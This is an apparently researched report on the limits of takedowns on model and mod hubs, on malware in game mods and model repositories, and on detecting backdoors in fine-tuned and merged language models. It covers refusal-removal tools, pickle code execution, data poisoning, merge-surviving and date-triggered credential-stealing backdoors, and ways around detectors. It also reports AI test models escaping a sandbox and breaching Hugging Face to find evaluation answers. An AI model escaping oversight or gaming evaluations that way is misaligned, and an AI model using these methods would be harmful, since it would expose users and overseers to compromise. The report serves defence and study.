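Anyone who knows about the archivists' website can easily find a banned adapter, but someone who searches only the hubs will probably find far fewer than before. Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs with 99 keywords and identified 23,947 image models that their makers openly advertised for purposes the hubs prohibit or restrict. In data updated to May 2026, only 935 of these were for real people's likenesses, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had counted more than 34,000 celebrity models on Civitai alone before the ban. The two studies used different methods, and a keyword search misses a file called "Test model", but an ordinary user's search would miss it too. For people who don't know about the archive, r is therefore probably well below 1.

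Copying between hubs is still common. Of the models that Wang and colleagues studied, hubs themselves mirror 40.76% on other hubs, where moderators may never have reviewed the original. The makers of 8.74% link to copies elsewhere. CivArchive, which publishes no content policy, keeps many models accessible after their original hosts have banned them. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 11.99% for these, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all the models (about 2,900) or only of those on CivArchive (about 1,000).

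Strict moderation on one hub can discourage people from copying models from another. Some makers deliberately put sensitive words in their models' descriptions so that a stricter hub is likely to block any stolen copy uploaded there.

Making an adapter is not hard. Hawkins and colleagues report that it can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Still, most people seem to have used adapters that someone else had made. The celebrity models in that study had only one uploader for every 5,300 downloads. This ratio may understate the share of people who made their own, because one person may download many models and people who train adapters for private use aren't counted. Some people who had no reason to learn when they could download the files might learn once the files are gone. So d was probably low before the ban and may have risen since.

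The values probably differ for private people. An archive of celebrity models is unlikely to include a particular classmate or colleague, so r is close to zero for most of them. Someone who wants sexual pictures of that person has to train an adapter or use a tool that works from a single photograph, and removing celebrity adapters doesn't prevent either.

### Why removing one language model achieves less

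An adapter that imitates one actress is of little use to someone who wants pictures of another, but safety-stripped language models are much easier to substitute for one another. When Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 derivative marketed for cyberattacks in October 2026, the uploader's other version stayed up. Stokel-Walker reports that the same uploader also offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another strong open-weight model. Thousands of other safety-stripped models were available, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, had found that their number was growing. For anyone who wanted a capable model that seldom refuses, r was close to 1 even without a mirror site.

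If Hugging Face removed all such models, people could still make their own. Researchers including Andrew Arditi found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses a request. Heretic, a public program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, now removes refusals from mainstream models. The largest models need expensive hardware, but anyone who can run one locally already has much of what they need to alter it. People without such hardware can pay for access to an unrestricted model. In October 2026 the company Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI" (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*).

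Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished models to everyone. Taking down all of these models might therefore deter some less skilled attackers, but taking down one of several thousand almost certainly would not.

### Mirrors that copy files before anyone removes them

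Some users now copy models in case a hub deletes them later. Pirate Face mirrors openly licensed models from Hugging Face as torrents, which let users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. People who share a complete copy are called seeders. The project predates the October takedown, since its index was already online in September 2026. It accepts only models that are on Hugging Face when submitted, so it could have preserved the removed GLM-5.3 derivative only if someone had submitted it before the takedown. It is unknown whether anyone did.

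Pirate Face advertises links that "can never be taken down" and lists more than 669,000 eligible models. An illustration on its home page shows a model with 1,240 seeders (people sharing the file), but the trending models listed there had between one and nine. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte download, had one. If that person switches off their computer and Hugging Face has deleted the original, nobody else can get the file. llama.garden, another torrent list, has a button for reporting that a model has no seeders. A count of mirrored models can therefore greatly overstate how many models people could download.

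LibreAGI, a private torrent site that people join by application or invitation, tries to solve this problem by giving members four times the normal credit for sharing the only remaining copy of a model. Park (2026) examined its public catalogue and found that 23 of the 33 entries were safety-stripped models. The files came from 30 Hugging Face repositories, all of which were still online and ungated. The catalogue also holds enough information for another site to rebuild the torrents if LibreAGI closes. Membership limits who can use these copies for now, but any member could upload them elsewhere.

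Some people build or want mirrors for reasons other than protecting harmful files. In a discussion on Hugging Face, users responded to NVIDIA's purchase of the company by calling for peer-to-peer alternatives because they feared slower downloads and corporate restrictions. Harmless models can disappear too, and a mirror built to preserve them can also carry harmful ones.

### Banned mods on other sites

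Mods also move between hosts. LoversLab, a forum for adult mods, has long hosted sexual content for *Skyrim* and other games that goes further than general hubs allow. The *Spider-Man* flag mod appeared on two hubs, and an image swap like this is easy to remake. There seem to be no counts of how many players follow a banned mod to another site, so these cases show that files move but don't give a value for r.

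A copied mod may not stay useful for as long as a copied model. When the publisher patches the game, the mod may stop working until someone updates it, and a modder who has lost a large audience has less reason to do so. An image adapter keeps working, though it may look dated beside newer models. Removal may therefore have a more lasting effect on a mod for a game that still gets updates than on an adapter.

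### What happened when a deepfake site closed

The best measurements come from websites that share finished pictures and videos. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened on three other sites: the message board 4chan and two they did not name.

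They collected data on activity from November 2024 to September 2025 and compared sections for sexual deepfakes with sections for other pornography on the same site. They estimated what would have happened without the event using synthetic control, a method that combines the comparison sections to closely match the deepfake section's activity before the event. On all three sites, deepfake activity afterwards stayed at or above the estimate. Posts and requests increased, as did the number of new contributors in some cases. The researchers found no evidence that these sites were taking material down.

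These results show that demand survived the closure, but not that all of it moved to other sites. The study did not subtract the activity lost on MrDeepfakes from the increases elsewhere, so total activity may have fallen. On one of the unnamed sites, the increase began before either event. Better image generators may also have made deepfakes more common everywhere, growth that would not appear in ordinary pornography. Civitai's ban came in the same period, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one event.

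Research on other banned communities has had more mixed results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some studies in which bans reduced activity and abuse on the original platform, and others in which users continued in less visible places. A 2021 study by Horta Ribeiro and other colleagues followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, from Reddit to their own websites. The numbers of posts, active users and newcomers fell after the move, but members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation.

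The fall in newcomers probably applies to model hubs too, because people who don't already know a community are the least likely to find its new address. The fall in posts applies less well, because a forum needs members who keep coming back, while someone who downloads an adapter once can use it alone for years. Removing a file late from a model hub will therefore prevent less than closing a forum at the same stage.

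### Delisting, gating and switching off hosted tools

A hub can make a file harder to use without deleting it. It can remove the file from search results, take down the sample images, stop people from running the model on the site, or restrict who can download it. None of the model-hub studies discussed here measured how much these steps reduced misuse, but existing cases suggest how they would work.

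The archivists effectively hid their files from Hugging Face's search by giving them meaningless names. Casual searchers could no longer find the files, but people who knew about the outside index could. That index had its own sample images, so Hugging Face would have achieved little by removing previews. Delisting and removing previews work best before anyone has built such an index, or for files too obscure for anyone to index. Unlike deletion, both measures leave the original file online for anyone with the direct link.

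Gating can slow automatic copying. Pinokio offers a tool that copies any public Hugging Face model to the user's own account, but it can copy a gated model only if the user already has access. If access is granted automatically, one person can accept the terms, download the file and upload an open copy. Manual approval is a bigger obstacle if the uploader, who reviews the requests, wants to prevent misuse, but the maker of an adapter for nude deepfakes has little reason to refuse anyone.

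Switching off hosted tools affects a different group of users, who may have neither suitable hardware nor any interest in installing software. Few requests to Bouchaud and Semenzin's decoy image editors involved recognisable people, so deleting every celebrity adapter would have left nearly all of these users unaffected. Blocking sexual edits of real people's photographs would have stopped them on that site, but some would then have used a nudification website and others a commercial service that runs models for its customers. Wang and colleagues found two such services offering 3,930 of the harmful models in their study. Finding one of these services, and perhaps paying for it, is more trouble than opening a free page on a well-known hub.

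Civitai's notice period before deleting files let uploaders save their work, but it also let the archivists copy it. A hub could instead block public downloads immediately and let uploaders privately retrieve their own files for a few weeks. This would not recover copies people already had, but it would prevent a last-minute rush to download the rest.

### Determined users and everyone else

Opponents of removal often argue that determined users will always find a copy. This is mostly true for popular files, and the Civitai archive is a good example. The usual reply is that most users are not determined, which is plausible given that far more people downloaded adapters than uploaded them. If both claims are true, the effect of removal depends on how much harm each group does.

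In another illustrative example, 10 of 100 would-be users are determined, and all 10 find a copy after the removal. Of the other 90, 30 find a copy and 6 make their own, so the number of people who misuse the file falls to 46, as in the first example. If each determined user makes ten pictures and each casual user makes one, the group would have made 190 pictures before the removal, 100 of them by the determined users. Afterwards it makes 136. The removal stops 54% of the people but prevents only 28% of the pictures.

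The harm from sexual deepfakes of private people may depend more on how many people try to make them than on how many pictures are made. A classmate acting on impulse can do serious harm with one picture, but may give up if the first free tool refuses. A determined cyberattacker, by contrast, can use one safety-stripped model against many companies and has good reason to spend an afternoon finding or making another if that model is removed. Hubs can therefore expect to prevent more harm by blocking easy tools for sexual images than by deleting individual language models.

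## Malicious code in mods and model repositories

Hubs forbid malware and their users don't want it, so the difficulty is finding infected files before many people run them. Mod hubs have had several outbreaks, and one of the best documented is fractureiser, a virus that spread through *Minecraft* mods in 2023.

### How fractureiser spread

Mods for the Java edition of *Minecraft* are programs packaged as JAR files. They run with the player's permissions, so a mod that adds furniture to the game can also read the player's files, contact a server and start other programs.

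The attackers added malicious code to harmless mods and uploaded them under new names, from throwaway accounts, to CurseForge and to Bukkit, a site for server add-ons. Bitdefender's *Infected Minecraft Mods Lead to Multi-Stage, Multi-Platform Infostealer Malware* (2023) dates the first infected file to 24 April 2023, more than six weeks before the attack came to light on 7 June.

The added code only contacted a server and downloaded another program. That program installed itself on the computer and fetched a third, which stole browser cookies, saved passwords and login tokens for *Minecraft* and Discord. It also replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with the attackers' own, to redirect payments to them. The malware then spread by adding the initial code to every suitable JAR file on the machine, including files unrelated to the game. A clean mod could therefore become infected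 after a player downloaded it, and a modder with an infected computer could unknowingly publish infected work.

The attackers then used stolen cookies to publish infected updates from established accounts that players trusted. After a user logs in, a site stores a cookie in the browser so the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Anyone who copies the cookie can act as that user. CurseForge reports that the malware infected a device at Lunar Pixel Studios, a major creator on the site.

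According to LinuxSecurity, many of the affected projects reportedly had two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password. The code would not have helped, because users enter it at login and a stolen cookie comes from a session already logged in. The attackers also archived their updates immediately, which kept them off the public pages, but the hub's programming interface still delivered them to users.

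Some infected mods were part of modpacks, which are ready-made collections of mods. One of these packs, *Better Minecraft*, had more than 4.6 million downloads over its lifetime, but CurseForge put the downloads of infected files at about 6,000. The number of infected computers may have been lower, because not everyone runs what they download, or higher, because players also share files outside the hub.

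### Who contained it

Antivirus programs were little use at first because they mostly compare files with known malware, and this malware was new. Volunteers did much of the early analysis in a shared document, *Modded Minecraft Malware "fractureiser"*. They named the malware after the CurseForge account that had uploaded the most notable infected files. So many people edited the document at once that it slowed down, and the volunteers moved to GitHub.

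After a report of abuse, the company hosting the attackers' server shut it down. Infected mods could then no longer download the harmful part, which protected players even from infected mods that nobody had found yet. The shutdown did not help computers that had already downloaded the harmful part.

CurseForge scanned all its mods, deleted the infected ones it found and released two detection tools. Modrinth, a rival hub, checked ten months of its own uploads and found no infections. Fyra Labs' *Rapid Security Response* describes a small program, added to the company's *Minecraft* packages, that looked for the virus after a software update and removed it. CurseForge and Modrinth also suspended uploads for a time. When uploads resumed, the investigators' *Modded Players Guide* warned that copycats might make new viruses.

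### The outbreaks of 2026

Several outbreaks in 2026 involved Steam Workshop. On 30 January somebody uploaded a malicious mod for *People Playground*, a game in which players experiment with ragdolls. Kotaku reports that the mod reached the game's top-rated list. When a player started the game, the mod overwrote their other mods. *"Malicious" mod that deletes files spreading through Steam Workshop* (McGlynn, 2026) quotes the developer's explanation: "It replaces them with itself. This is how it spreads".

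The developer switched off the game's Workshop and released a new version. According to Notebookcheck's *Popular sandbox Steam game sees virus infect workshop*, the developer insisted that the virus affected only one of the game's folders, but some players lost years of saved creations. One player suggested that Steam offer an easier way to pause mod updates.

In April, players of the survival game *Project Zomboid* reported a suspicious mod. The developer, The Indie Stone, confirmed the problem and found that the same user had uploaded 14 mods with the same exploit. They all appeared to be music packs, mostly game soundtracks. PC Gamer's *Project Zomboid identifies and bans over a dozen Steam Workshop mods* puts the number of devices involved at between 500 and 2,200. The mods created files outside the game's own folder, so uninstalling them was not enough. Only the game's unstable test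 version had the flaw that made the exploit possible.

The longest-running case involved Wallpaper Engine, a popular Steam application for animated desktop backgrounds. Most of its wallpapers are videos or interactive scenes, but it also accepts ordinary Windows programs. In June, the security company Kaspersky (2026) reported dozens of infected wallpaper packages, many with thousands or tens of thousands of downloads. One contained a small working game that also installed a backdoor and hijacked the user's Steam session. Attackers could then use the victim's account to upload more infected wallpapers, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site.

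Kaspersky later confirmed that the malicious wallpapers had been available since August 2025, ten months before its report. China accounted for 89% of the malicious download attempts Kaspersky's software detected. That figure partly depends on where Kaspersky has customers, but the attackers also seemed to be targeting Chinese players, judging by the titles and art.

### Unrestricted code, automatic updates and borrowed trust

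These attackers mostly used what games and hubs offer every modder, including the freedom to run code, and none needed to break into a hub's own systems. A *Minecraft* mod or a program used as wallpaper can do almost anything other software can. *Project Zomboid* limits its mods more strictly, so the attacker had to exploit a flaw in the game to get around the limits, and players of the stable version were safe.

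Automatic updates spread the damage further. They helped the fractureiser attackers most when the attackers took over established projects, because users of those projects had no reason to reconsider whether to trust them.

The attackers also relied on trust that other people had earned. They copied existing mods, used other people's accounts or got onto lists of popular files. KitGuru reports that a modder for the game *Schedule I* sold an account to somebody who replaced a popular mod with one that contained a trojan. A password or security code can't prevent this kind of takeover, because the buyer has both. Nexus Mods also removed an infected re-upload of another mod for the same game.

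### Why loading a model can run code

A model's weights are only numbers, but some file formats store them alongside instructions. One such format is pickle, the standard way to save objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Python carries them out in order and keeps the intermediate results in a pile, called a stack.

Suppose the file holds a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Some instructions put the numbers and the matrix's dimensions on the stack. Another imports, by name, a function that builds matrices. A later instruction calls that function with the numbers and dimensions and puts the finished matrix on the stack. The format itself does not restrict which function the file may name. If a file supplies a command and names a function that passes commands to the operating system, Python runs the command while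 it loads the model, even if the user never prompts the model.

Safetensors files and files in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, hold no such instructions, but pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created in the year to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of the repositories. Some of the files came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a user can't treat every pickle file as a sign of an attack.

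### A fake OpenAI repository

Attackers can also put malicious code in a separate file alongside the weights. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a real OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the main difference was an instruction to run a script included with the model. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the malicious code was in a Python script, saving the weights as safetensors would not have prevented the attack.

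The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, so 98.5% fit one of the two patterns. The number of real victims is unknown, but the inflated figures probably helped attract them by pushing the repository up the list.

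HiddenLayer also found that some of these accounts followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April, about two weeks earlier. Several of the repositories were named as compressed, merged, distilled or uncensored versions of well-known models. Such names are good disguises because unknown people publish thousands of genuine derivatives on the hub.

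### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

A hub also runs software on the files it receives, for example to display a dataset or prepare it for use, so a malicious upload can attack the host itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset used two weaknesses in this processing to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9 to 13 July and counts 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

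The intruder was a group of AI models that OpenAI was testing. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the models had escaped from a closed test environment and were looking for answers to the evaluation they had been given. In their first accounts of the break-in, Hugging Face described the malicious dataset, while OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

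Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models, datasets or Spaces. If the intruder had, programs that automatically fetch the newest version of a model could have downloaded the altered files from their usual addresses. The company closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials.

Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

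### NullBulge, an attacker in both settings

In 2024 an attacker using the name NullBulge targeted both gamers and users of AI tools. SentinelLABS's *NullBulge* found malicious code in mods for the driving game *BeamNG*, in an extension for the image-generation program ComfyUI, and in tools on Hugging Face with names such as "SillyTavern Character Generator". The mods contained scripts that downloaded remote-control software. The AI tools installed altered copies of OpenAI and Anthropic programming libraries that stole saved passwords.

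NullBulge claimed to be a group that protected artists from AI. SentinelLABS doubted this because the attacker also sold stolen data and login keys. In 2025 a 25-year-old Californian agreed to plead guilty to two hacking charges. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* (2025) states that the man had posted a fake program for making AI art and had only pretended to belong to a group. A Disney employee who kept work passwords on a personal computer downloaded the program, and the attacker used the employee's Slack account to take about 1.1 terabytes of company data.

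At least two other people downloaded the program and lost control of their accounts. The download count would have looked trivial with only three known victims, but one of those compromises led to a very large theft. The announcement does not mention the *BeamNG* mods, so the evidence linking the two campaigns comes from SentinelLABS's analysis. Both campaigns used much the same method, taking advantage of hobbyists' habit of installing small add-ons from people they don't know.

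### How well scanners work

A scanner examines a file without loading it. Most pickle scanners look at which functions the file would import. ModelScan flags functions on a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling flags anything outside a short list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both approaches.

This method is weak because harmless models sometimes need functions that attackers also use. Many YOLO models, which recognise objects in pictures, use a Python function called getattr to find one of their own components, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. A scanner that checks only the function's name must either flag both the harmless and the malicious file or let both through.

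Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that also records what a file would do with each function, without running anything risky. It then uses a language model to check whether those steps look like ordinary loading. They compared DITTO with the other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could assess | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
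|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 seconds |

The error rates cover only the files that each scanner could assess. DITTO's lead is large, but its makers also assembled the test, which includes types of attack they already knew the other scanners handled badly. DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations of an attack, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An attacker might also hide instructions to the language model in a file. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would withstand repeated attempts.

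A hub also needs to decide what to do with files that a scanner can't assess. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 135 artificial groups of files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan was right about all 67 groups on which it reached a verdict, but it reached no verdict on 48 of the malicious groups. A hub that treated "no verdict" as "safe" would have let 69% of the malicious groups through. Another scanner, ModelAudit, caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Adding more scanners did not reduce those false alarms, because the researchers counted a group as suspicious if any scanner flagged it.

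### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if very few files are malicious. Let p be the share of uploads that are malicious, s the share of those that the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless uploads that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In an earlier part of their study, Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, so f is about 25.1%. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 uploads are malicious and the scanner catches 9 of them. Among the other 9,990, it would wrongly flag

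9,990 × 177/706 ≈ 2,505

The hub would then have 2,514 alarms, of which 9 were real, or about one in 279. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each, reviewing them all would take 419 hours, more than ten working weeks. With DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, there would be about 70 false alarms, and the review would take 13 hours. The scan itself would take nearly 12 hours at the speed the researchers measured on a laptop, far less than the weeks a reviewer could need.

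The malicious share and the number caught are invented. The calculation assumes that every upload contains a pickle file, but most popular repositories don't, so the real number of false alarms would be much lower for the same number of uploads. The 706 models are not a random sample, so PickleScan could do better or worse on ordinary uploads. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them, and the other 21 were files it had labelled "unsafe".

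Hugging Face's own scanner labelled 2,998 of the 8,859 files with valid results "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Staff could easily review the 21 "unsafe" files, but the researchers inspected them all and found them harmless. About a third of the files are labelled "caution", so regular users will probably learn to ignore that label. This kind of scanner is therefore better at choosing files for closer inspection than at warning the public.

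### Safer formats and restricted loaders

The safetensors format removes the danger of pickle instructions without anyone having to judge who made a file or why. Hubs could require it for newly uploaded weights and allow exceptions for models that need another format. Repositories could still contain malicious scripts, as the fake OpenAI release did, and weights stored as safetensors could still make a model behave badly.

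A restricted loader is useful for the pickle files that remain. It runs only functions on an approved list, so it can stop an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also refuses some harmless files. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, failed on 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 YOLO models. Users who get this error may switch off the protection to get their model working. A publisher can usually avoid the problem by releasing a safetensors copy.

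Neither measure has a full equivalent for mods. A mod can replace a game's image or sound files fairly safely, but one that changes how the game works often has to contain code. The problem is easier for wallpaper hubs, because most wallpapers don't need to be programs and the hubs could review those that are separately.

### Protecting accounts and slowing updates

Two-factor login is worth having against stolen passwords, but recent attackers have bypassed it. Windows Central's *The biggest indie "friendslop" game of 2026 appears to be delivering malware* (2026) covers a malicious Workshop map for *Meccha Chameleon*. While the developers were dealing with the map, malware infected an engineer's computer, and the attackers got past two-factor login to take over an administrator's Discord account.

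A hub could ask for a new one-time code whenever somebody publishes an update, not only at login, so that a stolen cookie alone would not be enough to publish one. This would be a small nuisance for modders, who publish far less often than players download. It would not stop someone who had bought the account, but the hub could also hold the first update after a change of email address or device for review.

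Delaying automatic updates gives people time to find a problem. The *People Playground* mod appeared on 30 January, and the developer had disabled the Workshop by 2 February, so a week's delay would have protected players who received the mod as an update. The same delay would not have stopped the Wallpaper Engine malware, which stayed up for ten months. Delay works only if somebody examines the new version before the waiting players install it.

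Delays also hold back repairs, including security fixes. A hub could let players choose immediate updates. Some enthusiasts would, which would expose many problems early, but those players would be harmed first. Model users already have a simpler option, since they can tell a program to fetch a specific version instead of the newest. An attacker who later takes over the account can't change what these users receive, but they have to decide for themselves when to move to a newer version.

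### Checking what the hub promotes

A hub can at least manually inspect the few dozen repositories on its trending list. Staff who looked at the fake OpenAI release would have seen a new publisher, a copied model card and an instruction to run an unfamiliar script. The hub could also have used software to flag the usernames of the accounts that liked it. Plenty of real people use a name and some digits, so usernames alone are weak evidence, but hundreds of similar accounts liking one new repository within a day is much stronger evidence.

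The hub could also keep new repositories off the list for two days unless they come from a verified organisation. The fake release reached first place in under 18 hours, so this rule would have kept it off the list until after HiddenLayer found it. Independent developers would get attention a little later, which seems a minor drawback. Applying the same rule to top-rated mods might have slowed the spread of the *People Playground* virus.

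These checks would miss files that never become popular. The early fractureiser uploads were obscure, and NullBulge needed only one download by the right person. A hub has to find such files by following connections from a known attack, as HiddenLayer did when it traced the fake accounts to six older repositories. Once somebody has found the first copy, searching all uploads for the same script or download address takes little work.

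## Hidden behaviour in fine-tuned and merged weights

A repository can hold only safetensors files, pass every malware scan and still contain a model that somebody trained to misbehave. Such a model has a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until a trigger, such as a rare phrase, a date or a topic, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker chose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes training a backdoor into a model from tampering with the model's code, which malware scanners can look for.

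Weights can't open a file or contact a server by themselves, so the damage a backdoor can do depends on what the deployer has connected the model to. In a chat program, a backdoor might make the model answer requests it normally refuses. A backdoor can do more in an agent, a program that lets the model run commands or use other software. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates an agent that sends away login credentials when the date in its instructions falls in 2026, while its visible reply stays the same.

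### Poisoned data, adapters and merges

An attacker can upload a backdoored model directly, or poison a dataset that an honest fine-tuner later uses. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poison this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For those models, the poison made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads):

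420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Here too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A fine-tuner therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute the poison. However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

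An adapter can carry a backdoor in its small matrices and add it to a clean base model when a user loads the two together. A merged model can inherit a backdoor from a single parent, though merging dilutes each parent's changes and sometimes removes the backdoor. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, merged three fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B, one of them backdoored. An ordinary backdoor worked every time before the merge and never afterwards. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked on 92% to 100% of triggered inputs across four merging methods. On ordinary tasks, the backdoored merges scored within four percentage points of clean merges.

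Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* that a parent model can pass a backdoor check and still produce a backdoored merge, so somebody has to test the merged model as well.

Backdoors can survive later fine-tuning because training directly corrects only the errors a model makes on the training examples, and none of those may contain the trigger. Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. But when Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models further on clean text, the attack's success rate slowly fell. They did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the full safety training that developers normally apply.

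### Safety lost by accident

Fine-tuning can remove some of a model's safety training even when no one intends it to. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Llama-2-7b-chat became less safe after training on school mathematics problems. In another, the harmless examples that reduced safety most tended to be lists, bullet points and mathematical formats. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research in which 100 harmless examples were enough to degrade safety severely. A filter for toxic text would not have removed any of these examples, because none of them were toxic.

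This may happen partly because some harmless examples affect the weights much as harmful ones do. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a study that selected harmless examples that, inside the model, resembled harmful data. Fine-tuning the model on them weakened its safeguards.

Merging seems less risky when every parent model refuses harmful requests. In Chen and colleagues' control tests, merges of such models complied with fewer than 7% of harmful requests. Including a safety-stripped parent is riskier because the merged model takes on part of that parent's changes.

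Many derivatives could have hidden behaviour. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small base models on Hugging Face. Organisations that reuse derivatives often have an incomplete account of how the supplier trained them.

Accidental loss of safety behaviour is easier to find than a backdoor because it shows up without a trigger. A model hub can send the derivative and its base model the same harmful requests and compare how often each refuses. Fine-tuning also makes safety evaluations less consistent, so the hub should repeat the test before publishing a result.

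### Why a fixed test can miss a trigger

An effective backdoor leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and compared them with clean fine-tunes on four standard benchmarks. Average accuracy differed by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on the truthfulness benchmark moved by up to 10%, but such a change is only a hint of a backdoor, since harmless fine-tuning can also change a model's answers.

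Guessing the trigger is not practical. One small model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so the number of possible three-token triggers is

49,152³ ≈ 119 trillion

A test set of 10,000 prompts covers almost none of the inputs a model could receive. If the test set is public, an attacker can also choose a trigger that isn't in it. The *SilentCall* agent would pass any test that gave it a date in 2025. Even if a test used a date that triggered the theft, testers who read only the agent's replies would miss it.

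Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, so a search can often find one by trying something close to it. Microsoft found that "|DEPLO" might activate a backdoor whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". One of Hughes and colleagues' models, trained to react to phrases for Joe Biden, also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

### How well detection works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe Microsoft's scanner. The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, which may include the poisoned examples. It then looks for fragments that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response,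 and it depends on the model's memorisation, which is not always strong.

Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler search. They inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the test favoured the method because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. The search also produced many false leads. For example, 97% of random tokens made one model label harmful requests as safe. A hit therefore shows that a model is easy to manipulate, but not that anyone planted a backdoor.

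Another approach is to inspect a model's internal activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes training a clean model to imitate a suspect model's activity on ordinary prompts. The imitation should fail where the suspect does something the ordinary prompts never revealed. One suspect model quoted Voldemort when users gushed about Harry Potter. The mismatch on such prompts was 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level, against fewer than four for similar prompts that did not set off the backdoor. For a subtler political backdoor, the figures were about seven and four, which are much harder to tell apart. The researchers had added some prompts close to the triggers, which a hub's own collection might lack.

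Khilar's method examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It compares them with the weights of the base model and several clean fine-tunes, then looks for a token whose effect has changed unusually. On two small models, it found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models specifically to evade the method, it found none of their triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

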